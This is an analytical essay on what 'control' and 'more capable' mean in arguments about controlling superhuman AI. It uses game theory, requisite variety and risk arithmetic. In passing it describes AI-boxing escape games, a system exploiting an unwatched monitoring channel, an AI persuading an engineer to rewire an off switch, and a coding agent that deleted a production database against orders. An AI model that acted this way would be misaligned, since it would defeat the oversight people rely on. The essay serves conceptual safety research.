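# What "control" and "more capable" mean in claims about controlling superhuman AI

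## The claim and what it leaves undefined

The AI control problem is the question of how people could keep an artificial intelligence (AI) system under control once it is more capable than they are. Much of the argument about it depends on one claim of principle, that a less capable party can, or cannot, control a more capable one indefinitely. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) concludes without reservation that people cannot permanently control an artificial superintelligence (an AI far ahead of the best human minds across most kinds of thinking), because no design that would let them do so exists. Other work treats the matter as open. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists methods for letting less capable systems oversee more capable ones as a research aim, and warns that these might not scale to superhuman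 systems. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) also calls it an open question whether a system capable enough to resist correction could be designed to accept it.

Whether people can control an AI more capable than they are depends on what "control" and "more capable" mean. Suppose a town council hires an AI system to run its reservoir and pumps. The system beats every councillor at every planning and engineering test anyone has set. The councillors cannot tell a good pumping schedule from a bad one until weeks later. They can switch the pumps back to an old timer, and the system cannot interfere with the switch. When the timer runs the pumps, the low streets flood every few winters.

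Two visitors accept all of these facts, but one says the council controls the system and the other says it doesn't. The first means something like the International AI Safety Report's definition, quoted in *The Oversight Game* (2025), of control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. The second is closer to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which treats control as setting plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieving them. The council lacks control in this second sense because it wants dry streets and has no reliable way to get them. Inspecting the pumps again would not help the visitors agree. They could also disagree about which is "more capable", since the system scores higher on tests but the council is better able to stop the system than the other way around.

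Chin and colleagues find the same gap in the research literature, where even works that discuss loss of control at length often do not define control.

### Agents, strategies and orders

A few terms from decision theory make the disagreement easier to state. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes, so the council and the AI system are both agents. An agent's *environment* is everything else that affects the outcome of its actions. For the council, this includes the rain, the pumps and the AI system. A *strategy* is a rule that fixes an action for every situation the agent could meet, including situations that never arise. For example, "watch the river gauge, and throw the switch if it passes two metres" is a strategy, and the action "throw the switch" is only part of it. Claims about control are mostly claims about whether a particular kind of strategy exists.

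*Utility* is a number attached to an outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. *Expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is. Say the council gives a dry winter under the AI system a utility of 10, a serious flood −50, and an average winter on the timer 0. If the chance of a flood under the system is one in ten, leaving it on has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, which is higher than the timer's 0. If the chance is one in five, it falls to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2, and the council should throw the switch. Leaving the system on is the better bet in the one-in-ten case, but it does not secure a dry winter, because a flood could still happen.

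"More capable" presupposes a ranking. In a *total order*, any two things can be compared and the comparisons never run in a circle, as with people's heights. A *partial order* leaves some pairs incomparable. If one system is better at chess and worse at persuasion than another, a ranking that requires superiority at every task puts neither above the other. Some writers assume more than a ranking. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a "capability-control gap", the capabilities of AI systems minus society's capacity to monitor, constrain and interrupt them, and acknowledges that neither quantity has an agreed scalar measure. Subtraction also needs a common unit, so the gap can't yet be calculated.

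Precise terms also expose mistakes that ordinary prose hides. Yampolskiy reproduces an attempt by Worley to define alignment, meaning agreement between an AI's preferences and humanity's. An AI $A$ is aligned with humanity $H$ over a set of choices $X$ if, for all $x$ and $y$ in $X$,

$$U_H(x) \le U_H(y) \text{ implies } U_A(x) \le U_A(y),$$

where $U_H$ and $U_A$ are the two utility functions. Worley did not want to demand identical utility functions, partly because an AI will probably have preferences about matters to which humanity is indifferent. But take two choices between which humanity is indifferent. Then $U_H(x) = U_H(y)$, the inequality holds in both directions, and so the AI has to be indifferent as well. Read literally, the formula rules out the very preferences Worley meant to permit. It also counts an AI that is indifferent to everything as aligned with everybody.

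### "For every" and "there exists"

The claim that any superhuman AI can be controlled could mean that for each AI there is some method that controls it, or that a single method controls them all. The first doesn't imply the second, just as each lock on a street can have a key without one key opening them all.

Suppose an overseer can either log every action a system takes or ration its computing power, but not both. Logging controls system P but fails on system Q, while rationing controls Q but fails on P. Each system can then be controlled, but no single measure controls both, so an overseer who cannot tell P from Q before choosing may pick the one that fails.

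| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some more capable agent is controllable | One agent and one method that works on it | A proof that every method fails on every such agent |
| For every more capable agent there is a method | A working method for each agent, perhaps a different one each time | One agent on which every method fails |
| One method controls every more capable agent | A single method that works on all of them | For each method, one agent that defeats it |

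A single case is enough to show that a less capable party can control a more capable one, so a claim that this is impossible has to cover all agents and all methods, including methods nobody has thought of yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used the name "Friendly AI" for an AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he wrote that calling Friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind design, and "it only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier". An argument that finds, for each proposed method, some agent clever enough to defeat it shows only that no single method works on every agent, which is a much weaker claim than impossibility. Similarly, for any number of years, there might be a method that lasts that long, even if no method lasts for ever.

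Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, shows how much a conclusion can depend on the range of a "for every". In Rudnick's argument, a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than all humans, and solving the control problem would let some human limit what it can do. Whoever limits a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is. That human would then be at least as intelligent as something more intelligent than all humans, which is a contradiction.

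The argument depends entirely on the premise about limits, and Rudnick sees that a broader version, that nothing can limit a more intelligent agent, is false. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* is less intelligent than an ant but still limits what ants do. It infects them and makes them climb and bite down on a leaf, where it grows out of their bodies. Rudnick avoids this counterexample by confining the premise to superintelligences. But the restricted premise comes very close to the conclusion it is supposed to support, and Rudnick admits to not knowing for certain why superintelligence should be the exception.

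Two cases look like counterexamples even to the restricted premise. People might give an AI a goal while it is still no more intelligent than they are, and it might keep that goal as it improves. Or a superintelligence might consent to a limit. Rudnick accepts that both are logically possible but answers that neither is "significant" control. For Rudnick, a significant limit has to come from human intervention and last as long as the system does, but a goal could always drift and consent could always lapse. Even a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the machine's memory might change its goal.

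Like the two visitors, Rudnick and Rudnick's opponents can agree that a machine kept its human-given goal for a thousand years and still disagree about whether anyone controlled it. Rudnick's standard, which demands certainty, is also too strict for the argument. A stray particle can undo a limit no matter who set it, so even an overseer *more* intelligent than the machine would fail the test, although Rudnick allows that such an overseer could succeed. The argument therefore depends largely on the demand for certainty and less on the difference in intelligence.

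### What Yampolskiy found, and the case he chose

Yampolskiy starts from the computer science practice of checking that a problem is not provably unsolvable before spending resources on it. He knew of no published proof, or even rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable in principle, and he found little rigour among those who call it unsolvable. Both sides mostly offered opinions, a few with probabilities. Tobias Baumann put successful alignment at about 80 percent after allowing for other people's views, and Jessica Taylor put about 1 percent on humanity solving the problem within twenty years. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Baumann was estimating a "narrow" alignment with the goals of an AI's operators, while Taylor had fully automated, self-sustaining cognitive systems in mind.

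Yampolskiy's list of definitions of the control problem and related terms, such as AI safety and alignment, has 38 entries, and they do not describe one problem. One definition requires an AI to achieve what people would have wished on reflection. A superintelligence could meet it while ignoring every order, but would then fail the definition that requires systems to stay "strictly under human control". Another entry defines success as a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, which no single machine could satisfy however well it behaved. Another concerns people's ability to regain control after the normal ways of instructing a system fail. The last entry, from a 2018 course at Berkeley, concerns how to keep "sufficient control, indefinitely" over entities more intelligent, "and in that sense more powerful", than humans. It doesn't specify what the control has to be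 sufficient for. It also treats intelligence as a kind of power, which the council with its switch gives some reason to doubt.

In his own synthesis, Yampolskiy asks how humanity can remain "safely in control" and still benefit from a superior intelligence. He makes clear who should be in control but says little there about what control consists of. He does then sort control into four types, ranging from literal obedience to leaving every decision to the machine.

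He does specify that the agent to be controlled is the worst case, which he takes to be recursively self-improving superintelligence. Such a system redesigns itself to become more capable, then uses the gain to redesign itself again. He takes this approach from cryptography and complexity theory, which judge methods against the hardest case, and reasons that a method able to handle that case could handle easier variants as well.

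That reasoning is sound for a solution, but an impossibility result for the hardest case does not extend to easier ones. Even if nobody can control a system that rewrites itself without limit, people might still be able to control one that is much more capable than they are but cannot rewrite itself. Yampolskiy leaves easier cases to future work and allows that some types of control may be possible in some situations. Yet his conclusion opens with a sentence about less intelligent and more intelligent agents in general. Only the bracketed words "people" and "artificial superintelligences" narrow it, and without them it would also cover the fungus and the ant.

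### Two meanings of "impossible"

"Impossible" needs the same care. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people use the word to mean either "mathematical proof of impossibility conditional on specified axioms" or "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky added that he had always used it in the second sense, while Yampolskiy sets out to prove impossibility.

Confusing problems that look impossible with those proven impossible can distort a count of opinions. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky (2008) calls building a Friendly AI impossible but also writes that it is "not truly impossible". Yampolskiy's survey quotes the essay twice, once among the views that control is achievable and once among the objections to it. Both placements are fair, given how the essay uses "impossible". Yudkowsky advises that a problem that merely looks impossible may look less so after a year or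 five of study. Study does not weaken a valid proof, but a proof depends on its axioms, so someone who rejects an axiom or means something else by "control" can accept every step without changing their opinion.

### The blanks a proof has to fill

A claim about control becomes provable or refutable only once it is specific on seven points.

A claim about controlling AI may leave undefined who is in control. Chin and colleagues stress that, in the same situation, one group may be in control while another has lost it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes the standpoint of the system's developer, but a developer's control does little for a public that distrusts the developer. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *designing for perpetual control* noted that it was unclear whether humans were meant to control a population of superintelligences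 or the population was meant to control itself.

*Over which outcomes.* The council can decide whether the AI system runs. It cannot decide whether the streets stay dry.

The claim leaves undefined how reliable control must be. Yudkowsky has played games in which he acts as an AI confined to a box and tries, through conversation alone, to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. Rudnick cites two games, both of which Yudkowsky won, as evidence that boxes fail. *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* reports three more, of which he won one and lost two, so the gatekeepers held out in two of the five games. Yudkowsky's three wins refute any guarantee that a human gatekeeper will hold out, but they don't settle whether gatekeepers could meet a weaker standard.

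*For how long.* "Permanently", "indefinitely" and "until the system is replaced" are different claims.

*Against which agents.* The answer might be one particular system, every system of some class, or the worst system imaginable.

The claim leaves "more capable" undefined. Which of two parties ranks higher can depend on whether capability means test scores, breadth of skills or actual power to bring things about.

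The claim leaves the overseer's starting position undefined. Rudnick compares control to a fair game of chess against AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, and grants that a person might win by taking days over each move while the program had minutes, or by getting help from a stronger computer. Both would be cheating at chess, but Rudnick says the only rules in the world at large are the laws of physics. Those laws do not prevent an overseer from starting with more time or more help.

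With the blanks in place, the claim is that overseer H, starting from position s, has a strategy that keeps the outcome inside the set G for a time T with probability at least p. The same strategy must work against every agent in the class K, and every agent in K is more capable than H by the measure m. The claim would be weaker if H could use a different strategy for each agent. The two impossibility arguments fill the blanks as follows.

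| Blank | Yampolskiy | Rudnick |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls (H) | Humanity | At least one human |
| Over which outcomes (G) | Safety and human control together | Any limit on the system that humans brought about |
| How surely (p) | 100 percent | No open possibility that the limit lapses |
| For how long (T) | Permanently | As long as the system functions |
| Against which agents (K) | Recursively self-improving superintelligence | Every artificial superintelligence |
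| More capable in what sense (m) | A "superior form of intelligence", with no measure attached | Far better than the best human minds across many general domains |
| Starting position (s) | Absent from his definition of the problem | A "fair game" within the laws of physics |

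## Control as the power to secure an outcome, and for how long

Game theory has an exact version of the idea that an overseer can keep the outcome inside a chosen set. Let H be the overseer, the party meant to stay in control, and let A be the agent, the AI system that H is supposed to control. Each picks a strategy, and the two strategies together produce an outcome, written $o(s_H, s_A)$. H can *force* a set of outcomes $X$ if

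$$\exists s_H \;\, \forall s_A : \; o(s_H, s_A) \in X.$$

In words, H has one strategy that keeps the outcome inside $X$ whatever A does. An *effectivity function* lists all the sets that each party, or group of parties, can force the outcome into.

The council with the AI-run pumps can force the outcome "the timer runs the pumps", because throwing the switch brings it about whatever the AI system does. It can't force "the streets stay dry", because a bad winter floods the low streets when the timer runs the pumps, and a flood could still happen when the AI system runs them. The rain has to count here as one of the opponent's moves, since the council doesn't choose it either.

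Anyone who can force a set of outcomes can also force every set that contains it, and every party can force the set of all possible outcomes, whatever it does. "Humanity can control a superintelligence" is therefore informative only for sets of intermediate size, because it is trivially true if the set is wide enough and almost certainly false if the set is a single exact future.

If one party can force an outcome, the other can't force the opposite. *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) proves this by contradiction. Suppose H could force an outcome in $X$ and A could force an outcome outside $X$. If both used their forcing strategies, the outcome would be both inside and outside $X$, which is impossible. So if the council can force the system off, the system can't force itself to stay on. The proof doesn't depend on how intelligent either party is. Intelligence can affect which strategies each party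 has, but a forcing strategy works against every strategy the other party has.

Wang sorts a party's power over a yes-or-no question into four kinds. The party may be able to force either answer ("full control"), only yes, only no, or neither ("full inability"). If H has full control, A has full inability. The reverse doesn't hold, because A and the council may both be unable to settle whether the streets flood, so showing that an AI lacks control over something doesn't show that people have it.

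Full inability also matters for containment. Wang points out that an AI that cannot force a breach of its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) could still have leverage if it is the only party that can guarantee there won't be one. He suggests that a robust sandbox may need the AI to be unable to force either result. This standard is demanding, since a pump controller that could guarantee dry streets would fail it, even though its purpose is to keep the streets dry.

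An overseer may be able to force each of two results but not both together, and a list of forceable sets leaves this out. The council can force "the AI makes no pumping errors this winter" by switching it off. It can also force "the AI stays in charge of the pumps" by leaving it on, if the system always runs when allowed to. It cannot force both, because they need different actions. Yampolskiy requires safety and human control together, so showing that people can secure each one separately would not meet his requirement.

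Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers*, describe a different gap. A senior robot can open a warehouse gate, close it, or delegate the choice to a junior robot. Delegation works in one version of the example, but in the other it is broken and the gate closes. In both versions the senior robot can force the gate open or closed and the junior robot can force neither, so a list of what each robot can force is the same. But the senior robot can hand over the decision only in the version where delegation works. Chen and colleagues therefore also record "actual powers", the exact range of outcomes that an action leaves open to the others. People who want to benefit from a more capable agent have to leave it some decisions, so they need the power to leave outcomes open as well as the power to force them.

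### Having an answer to every move

A weaker kind of power reverses the order of the two quantifiers:

$$\forall s_A \;\, \exists s_H : \; o(s_H, s_A) \in X.$$

In the weak form, H has a response to each move A might make that secures the outcome, but different moves may need different responses. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, calls the strong form α-effectiveness and the weak form β-effectiveness.

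The game of matching pennies shows the difference between them. H and A each lay down a coin, heads or tails. H wins if the coins match and A wins if they don't. H can answer each of A's moves by copying it, but no single choice matches both, so H can't force a match. Likewise, A can answer each of H's moves by playing the opposite, but can't force a mismatch. Anyone who counts the weak form, having an answer to each move, as control must therefore accept that two opponents can both have control over the same result, one to bring it about and the other to prevent it.

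The winner depends on what each player knows when choosing. If H sees A's coin first, H can copy it and force a match. If A sees H's coin first, or predicts it perfectly, A can force a mismatch. So the reassurance that people will always be able to respond to an AI is worth little unless they find out what it has done while they can still act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives similar conditions for human intervention: enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable means of stopping the activity.

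H can also defend against prediction by tossing the coin. If A can't see how it lands, the coins match with probability one half, whatever A does and however intelligent it is. A can hold H to one half in the same way. As Aumann notes, the strong and weak forms coincide in every two-player game once players can randomise and only average payoffs matter. If H learns that A plays heads 70 percent of the time, H can win 70 percent of the time by always playing heads. But A can avoid this by playing each side equally often, so learning A's odds doesn't raise the average that H can guarantee. Because the guarantee covers only the average, H's chance of getting ten matches in a row is still just 1 in 1,024.

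The two forms also differ in a game with three players. In Aumann's example, a pair of allies faces a third player, and each side has two moves. Two of the four combinations give both allies zero. In a third, the first ally gains 1 and the second loses 1, and in the fourth these results are reversed. If the allies know how often the third player makes each move, they can mix their own moves so that neither loses on average. But no single mixture protects both allies against everything the third player could do. "Humanity" is also made up of parties with separate stakes, so a government and a company might have a good joint response to each policy an AI could adopt, but no single policy they could choose in advance that would protect both.

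### Reaching a state and absorbing disturbances

Engineers use "controllable" in another sense. A system is controllable if, from any starting state, some input takes it to any chosen target state in a finite time. Imagine two water tanks and a pump that can add or remove water. If the pump serves the upper tank, which drains into the lower one, the right sequence of pumping can bring both levels to any target. If instead the pump feeds two identical tanks equally, it can never change the difference between their levels, so the pair is not controllable. This definition includes no opponent, and it concerns reaching a state, not staying there. It also requires only that a suitable input exists. The town's reservoir could be fully controllable in this sense while nobody on the council knew which input to use. (Supervisory control theory, a separate branch of engineering, has its own meaning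 for the word, based on which events a controller can disable.)

Staying in an acceptable state means coping with disturbances. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and living things), found a limit on how well any regulator can do this, called the *law of requisite variety*. He applied it to the control of complex systems in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications* (Ashby, 1991; first published in 1958).

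Suppose there are eight possible disturbances and H has two responses. H sees the disturbance before responding. Suppose also that, for any given response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Here is one such case, with the outcomes labelled a to h:

| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome under response P | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
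| Outcome under response Q | e | f | g | h | a | b | c | d |

If H answers disturbances 1 to 4 with P and 5 to 8 with Q, only a, b, c and d ever happen. H can't reduce the eight disturbances to fewer than four outcomes, because each outcome appears at most once in each of the two rows and so can result from at most two disturbances. By the same reasoning, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes. The bound applies even though H moves last, so it also applies when H has to commit in advance.

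The law limits the number of outcomes, but it doesn't address whether they are bad. So it doesn't prove that people cannot control a superhuman agent, even if the agent can do far more things than they have responses for. If a, b, c and d are all acceptable, H controls the result completely with two responses against eight disturbances. Similarly, a council that wants the reservoir level anywhere within a two-metre band doesn't need a separate response for every shower.

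H can also reduce the disturbances before having to respond. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a version with a term for buffering:

$$V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - K.$$

Here $V$ measures variety on a logarithmic scale, $E$ is the set of outcomes, and $K$ is the variety that passive buffering removes. Eight disturbances are 3 bits and two responses are 1 bit, so the bound is 2 bits, or four outcomes. If a bigger reservoir absorbs another bit, the bound falls to two outcomes. Restricting an AI system's permissions also removes variety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that bounded permissions can reduce the burden on human supervisors, who then don't have to approve every action. If an agent has only two of its eight moves available, two responses may be enough to hold it to a single outcome.

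The premise that different disturbances always lead to different outcomes can fail too. A working off switch produces the same outcome, "off", under all eight disturbances, so one response is enough. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth may cause designers to miss options. The off switch is an example of such an option.

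The law does rule out some kinds of control. If only three outcomes are acceptable and the premise holds, H can handle at most six of the eight disturbances. If all eight are equally likely, H fails at least a quarter of the time. A proof that people can't control superhuman AI would need to show three things that we can't establish by counting the agent's options: that the acceptable outcomes are too few, that people can't shrink the agent's range of action, and that no single response handles many of its moves.

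### Control over an AI and control over what people care about

The definition of forcing takes a set of outcomes as given and does not specify who chose it. Chin and colleagues define control to include setting goals as well as achieving them. They also require that a goal not be inevitable, so wanting the sun to rise does not give anyone control over the sunrise. Failing to travel faster than light is not a loss of control either, because that goal was never attainable.

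In Chin and colleagues' account, control has four requirements. First, people must be able to set goals, and to reset them when they fail or are no longer worth having. Second, they need a working *control loop*, repeatedly sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Third, they need enough variety in Ashby's sense. A heating system, for example, must be strong enough for a blizzard, and even a strong one fails if its thermostat reads the temperature once a year. Only the variety a system will actually use counts, so a powerful heater fails this requirement if its settings never allow full power. Fourth, the parts of the system must have compatible goals, as when a delivery company depends on its drivers wanting to arrive on time.

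The council can set goals, but its control loop is slow because it learns only weeks later whether a pumping schedule was good. Its only intervention is the switch, which hands pumping over to a timer that can't cope with the worst winters. Better gauges and a better timer might give the council control over flooding without any change to the AI. The weak timer could also make it unacceptable to use the switch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards.

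This separates control over an AI from control over what people care about. Most of the literature on loss of control is about whether people can constrain the AI. Chin and colleagues give priority to control over what people care about, and illustrate it with a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he can't cook. People can lose this kind of control without any AI gaining it. If courts receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can check, they lose some of their ability to establish facts, even though no AI is deciding the cases. For this reason, Chin and colleagues hold that AI far below superintelligence can already cause a loss of control.

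In the opposite case, the council gets a new system that keeps the streets dry and adapts whenever the council changes its mind, but the switch no longer works. The council can't force the system off, so it has lost control of the AI. But it still sets goals and reliably achieves them, and Chin and colleagues say their framework doesn't require direct control over AI systems. The two accounts differ because the power to force the system off has to work against everything the system *could* do, while "reliably" can mean only that things go well given what the system is actually disposed to do. The council's control in that second sense could disappear if those dispositions changed.

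Chin and colleagues leave context to determine what "plausibly attainable" and "reliably" mean. A prisoner who wants only to read, and always has a book, sets an attainable goal and achieves it. Similarly, if an AI slowly narrowed what people could attain, they might still achieve every goal open to them and so appear to remain in control. Chin and colleagues do count losing the ability to set goals in one domain as a partial loss of control, but applying this requires a list of the domains that matter, drawn up before the narrowing begins.

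Other definitions of control are so strict that nobody meets them. Chin and colleagues discuss the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, who hold that an outsider can only "perturb" a social system, never control it. In that sense people can't control a superintelligence, but they can't control a parliament or a school either, so the claim doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. Chin and colleagues reply that their own concept of control is close to the alternatives Watson and Brezovec recommend, such as shaping conditions instead of issuing commands.

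The physicist Anthony Aguirre returns the focus to the AI system. Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, defines "meaningful human control" as having five properties:

- *Comprehensibility*: people can understand the system.
- *Goal modification*: they can change what it is trying to do.
- *Behavioural boundaries*: they can set limits that it keeps to.
- *Decision override*: they can reverse particular decisions.
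- *Emergency shutdown*: they can turn it off.

Aguirre concludes that this level of control over superintelligence is essentially unattainable, partly because people would face a faster and more strategic opponent. Since the definition requires all five properties, ruling out any one of them is enough to support this conclusion. If nobody could understand a superintelligence, it would be beyond meaningful control even with a perfect off switch. The conclusion is therefore easier to establish than the claim that people couldn't stop such a system, and it doesn't imply that claim. Grouping the five properties still makes sense because using one can depend on having another. The council has a shutdown switch but doesn't know when to use it, because it can't judge pumping schedules.

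All five properties also concern the AI rather than whether the streets flood, so the council could understand, redirect, limit, override and shut down its system and still have flooded streets.

In an earlier essay, summarised in Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary*, Aguirre asks how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict. Forcing offers a partial answer. The council doesn't need to predict the next pumping schedule to know that the switch will stop it, but it does need to know what *kinds* of move the system has. If the system can persuade an engineer to rewire the switch, and the council's analysis leaves that move out, its proof that the council can stop the system doesn't apply to the real situation. A more capable agent is more likely to have moves that nobody listed, so Aguirre's question is strongest on this point.

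In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider defines complete control as full predictability of an AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable. But full predictability is neither necessary nor sufficient for forcing an outcome. Astronomers can predict an eclipse but not prevent it, while a person who can't predict the next number from a machine that prints random numbers can still unplug it.

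The council's situation comes out differently under these meanings:

| Meaning of control | Does the council have it? |
|---|---|
| Forcing "the timer runs the pumps" | Yes, because the switch works whatever the system does |
| Forcing "the streets stay dry" | No, because some winters defeat the timer and the AI might fail |
| Chin and colleagues, with dry streets as the goal | No, because the council cannot reliably achieve it |
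| Aguirre's five properties | No, because the council cannot understand the schedules well enough to judge them |
| Haider's complete control | No, because the council cannot fully predict the system |

### How long control can last

A switch that works today may not work in a century. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), an earlier version of Yampolskiy's paper, denies that people can "permanently" control superintelligences. The word "permanently" raises a question of arithmetic that has little to do with AI.

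Let $r_t$ be the chance that people lose control in year $t$, given that they have kept it until then. For now, suppose that any loss is final. The chance that they still have control after $n$ years is

$$(1-r_1)(1-r_2)\cdots(1-r_n).$$

If the risk of losing control is 1 percent every year, the chance of keeping it for $n$ years is $0.99^n$. That is about 37 percent for 100 years and about 0.004 percent for 1,000 years, and it approaches zero as $n$ grows. If the risk instead starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total risk can never exceed 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 percent, so people have at least a 98 percent chance of keeping control forever.

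A falling risk isn't always enough. Suppose it is 1 percent in the first year, half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third, and so on. These numbers also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit.

| Yearly risk | Control kept for 100 years | For 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 1%, 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4%, … | 95% | 93% | 0% |
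| 1%, 1/2%, 1/4%, 1/8%, … | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In general, control has a positive chance of lasting for ever only if the yearly risks have a finite sum. Because $1 - r \le e^{-r}$, the chance of keeping control for $n$ years is at most $e^{-(r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_n)}$, which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite and no single year makes loss certain, the chance of keeping control for ever is positive.

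With the risks in the middle row of the table, the chance that people remain in control falls to zero in the limit, but after a million years it is still about 87 percent. The claims that control cannot last for ever and that it can last as long as anyone cares about could therefore both be true.

How fast the risk has to fall depends on the pattern of decline. If it starts at 1 percent and halves every year, it would have to be about 1 in 52 million in year 20, which seems a lot to ask of any safety programme. But risks of 1 percent divided by the square of the year (1 percent, then a quarter of 1 percent, then a ninth) also have a finite sum, and with that pattern the risk in year 20 would only have to be 1 in 40,000. However, the agents may become more capable in the meantime, so safeguards would have to improve faster than the agents do.

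A constant risk of losing control, like Rudnick's cosmic ray, eventually ends control by an overseer of any intelligence. Even if the risk is only one in a million per year, control has about a 99 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years but no chance of lasting for ever. An argument that less intelligent overseers in particular will lose control therefore needs a reason why the difference in intelligence keeps the risk from falling fast enough for control to last.

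The result changes again if people can recover from a loss. Suppose they lose control with a 1 percent chance each year and always regain it a year later. They will almost certainly keep losing control from time to time, for ever, but they will be in control about 99 percent of the time. *On Controllability of AI* calls for an "undo" button in case putting AI in control turns out badly. Someone who used that button would regain control, but would not have kept it "indefinitely" if the word means without interruption.

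Official definitions differ on whether a loss of control still counts if people can easily reverse it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report adds that there must be no clear path to regaining control. In one incident, a coding system wiped a company's production database after being told not to change anything. This arguably counted as loss of control under the Code but not under the Report, because people could easily take back control. An estimate of yearly risk based on one definition could therefore be far too high or too low under the other.

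Stix and colleagues propose two scales rather than one. *Severity* measures how many people an event affects, and how badly. *Persistence* measures how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more harm and to interrupt harm already under way, but not how hard it is to repair the damage. They use these scales to define three categories. "Deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily, "Bounded" loss of control is great damage that they can contain with difficulty, and "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximal harm, such as human extinction.

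Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see where published scenarios fall. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the 12 scenarios ended in human extinction. None of the 12 counts as a Deviation, because the boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion.

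Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both scales because the scenarios contained too little detail to estimate persistence separately. Their graph therefore can't show a case that is severe but brief, or one that is mild but impossible to stop. This is a serious gap for assessing lasting control, which depends mainly on persistence. Both scales also measure harm, but people can lose control without being harmed. For example, a system that ignored its off switch but ran the pumps perfectly would score close to zero on severity.

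Stix and colleagues expect that once AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control, society will very probably face such a threat eventually. Solving alignment would not remove the threat, they argue, because ordinary malfunctions could still occur. They conclude that people would have to hold this vulnerability in "perennial suspension" through monitoring, limits on what systems can do, and emergency plans. Their expectation of an eventual threat is mathematically sound if the risk of malfunction stays above some fixed level. But people would not necessarily lose control, since they might contain each malfunction, and the chance of failing to contain one could fall quickly enough for the sum of those chances over time to stay finite.

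### Average cases and worst cases

There are two very different ways to estimate the yearly risks in these sums. An *average-case* figure measures how often a safeguard works across the situations people expect. Expected utility is also an average. A *worst-case* figure measures how well the safeguard works against the most damaging thing the agent could do, and forcing is a worst-case idea in the same sense.

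Suppose a system could leak data through any of 100 channels, and a monitor watches 99 of them. The monitor catches 99 percent of leaks if the system picks channels at random, but none if the system knows which channel is unwatched and uses it. An average catch rate measured on weaker systems can therefore be badly wrong for a more capable one, which is better at finding the unwatched channel.

Randomising helps here, as it did in matching pennies. If people can watch only ten of the 100 channels, a fixed choice of ten gives a worst-case catch rate of zero. Choosing ten at random each time, in a way the system can't observe or predict, gives a catch rate of 10 percent whichever channel it uses. That is much lower than 99 percent, but greater intelligence doesn't reduce it, provided the list of 100 channels is complete.

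Worst-case figures can also be too pessimistic. Almost any safeguard fails if the agent is allowed every physically possible move, including moves that no real system would discover or choose. But anyone who uses an average instead has to explain why it will still hold for the next, more capable system. If the yearly risk measured on systems that never looked for the unwatched channel is 1 percent, the risk from the first system that does look could be close to 100 percent.

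## How control differs from alignment

An aligned AI system, one whose preferences agree with its overseers', can still leave people with no say, and a system that shares none of their preferences can obey every order. Yampolskiy's four types of control mix the two properties. He illustrates them with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- *Explicit control*: the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
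- *Implicit control*: the car stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder.
- *Aligned control*: the car guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop.
- *Delegated control*: the car doesn't wait for a command. It stops at a gym, because it believes the passenger could use a workout.

In the last case, Yampolskiy writes, the AI is in control. It is harder to say at which step the passenger lost control, because each example gives only one response to one situation. Suppose the passenger in the third car says, "I don't need a restroom, I feel sick, pull over here." If the car pulls over, the passenger still decides where it stops, and the rest stop was just a wrong guess. If the car drives on because of its own guess about what the passenger needs, the passenger has lost control, even if the guess is right. Likewise, a passenger whose car heads to the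 gym uninvited is still in control if the car turns round when told to. Whether the passenger is in control therefore depends on whether the car obeys when the passenger objects, which the four labels don't specify.

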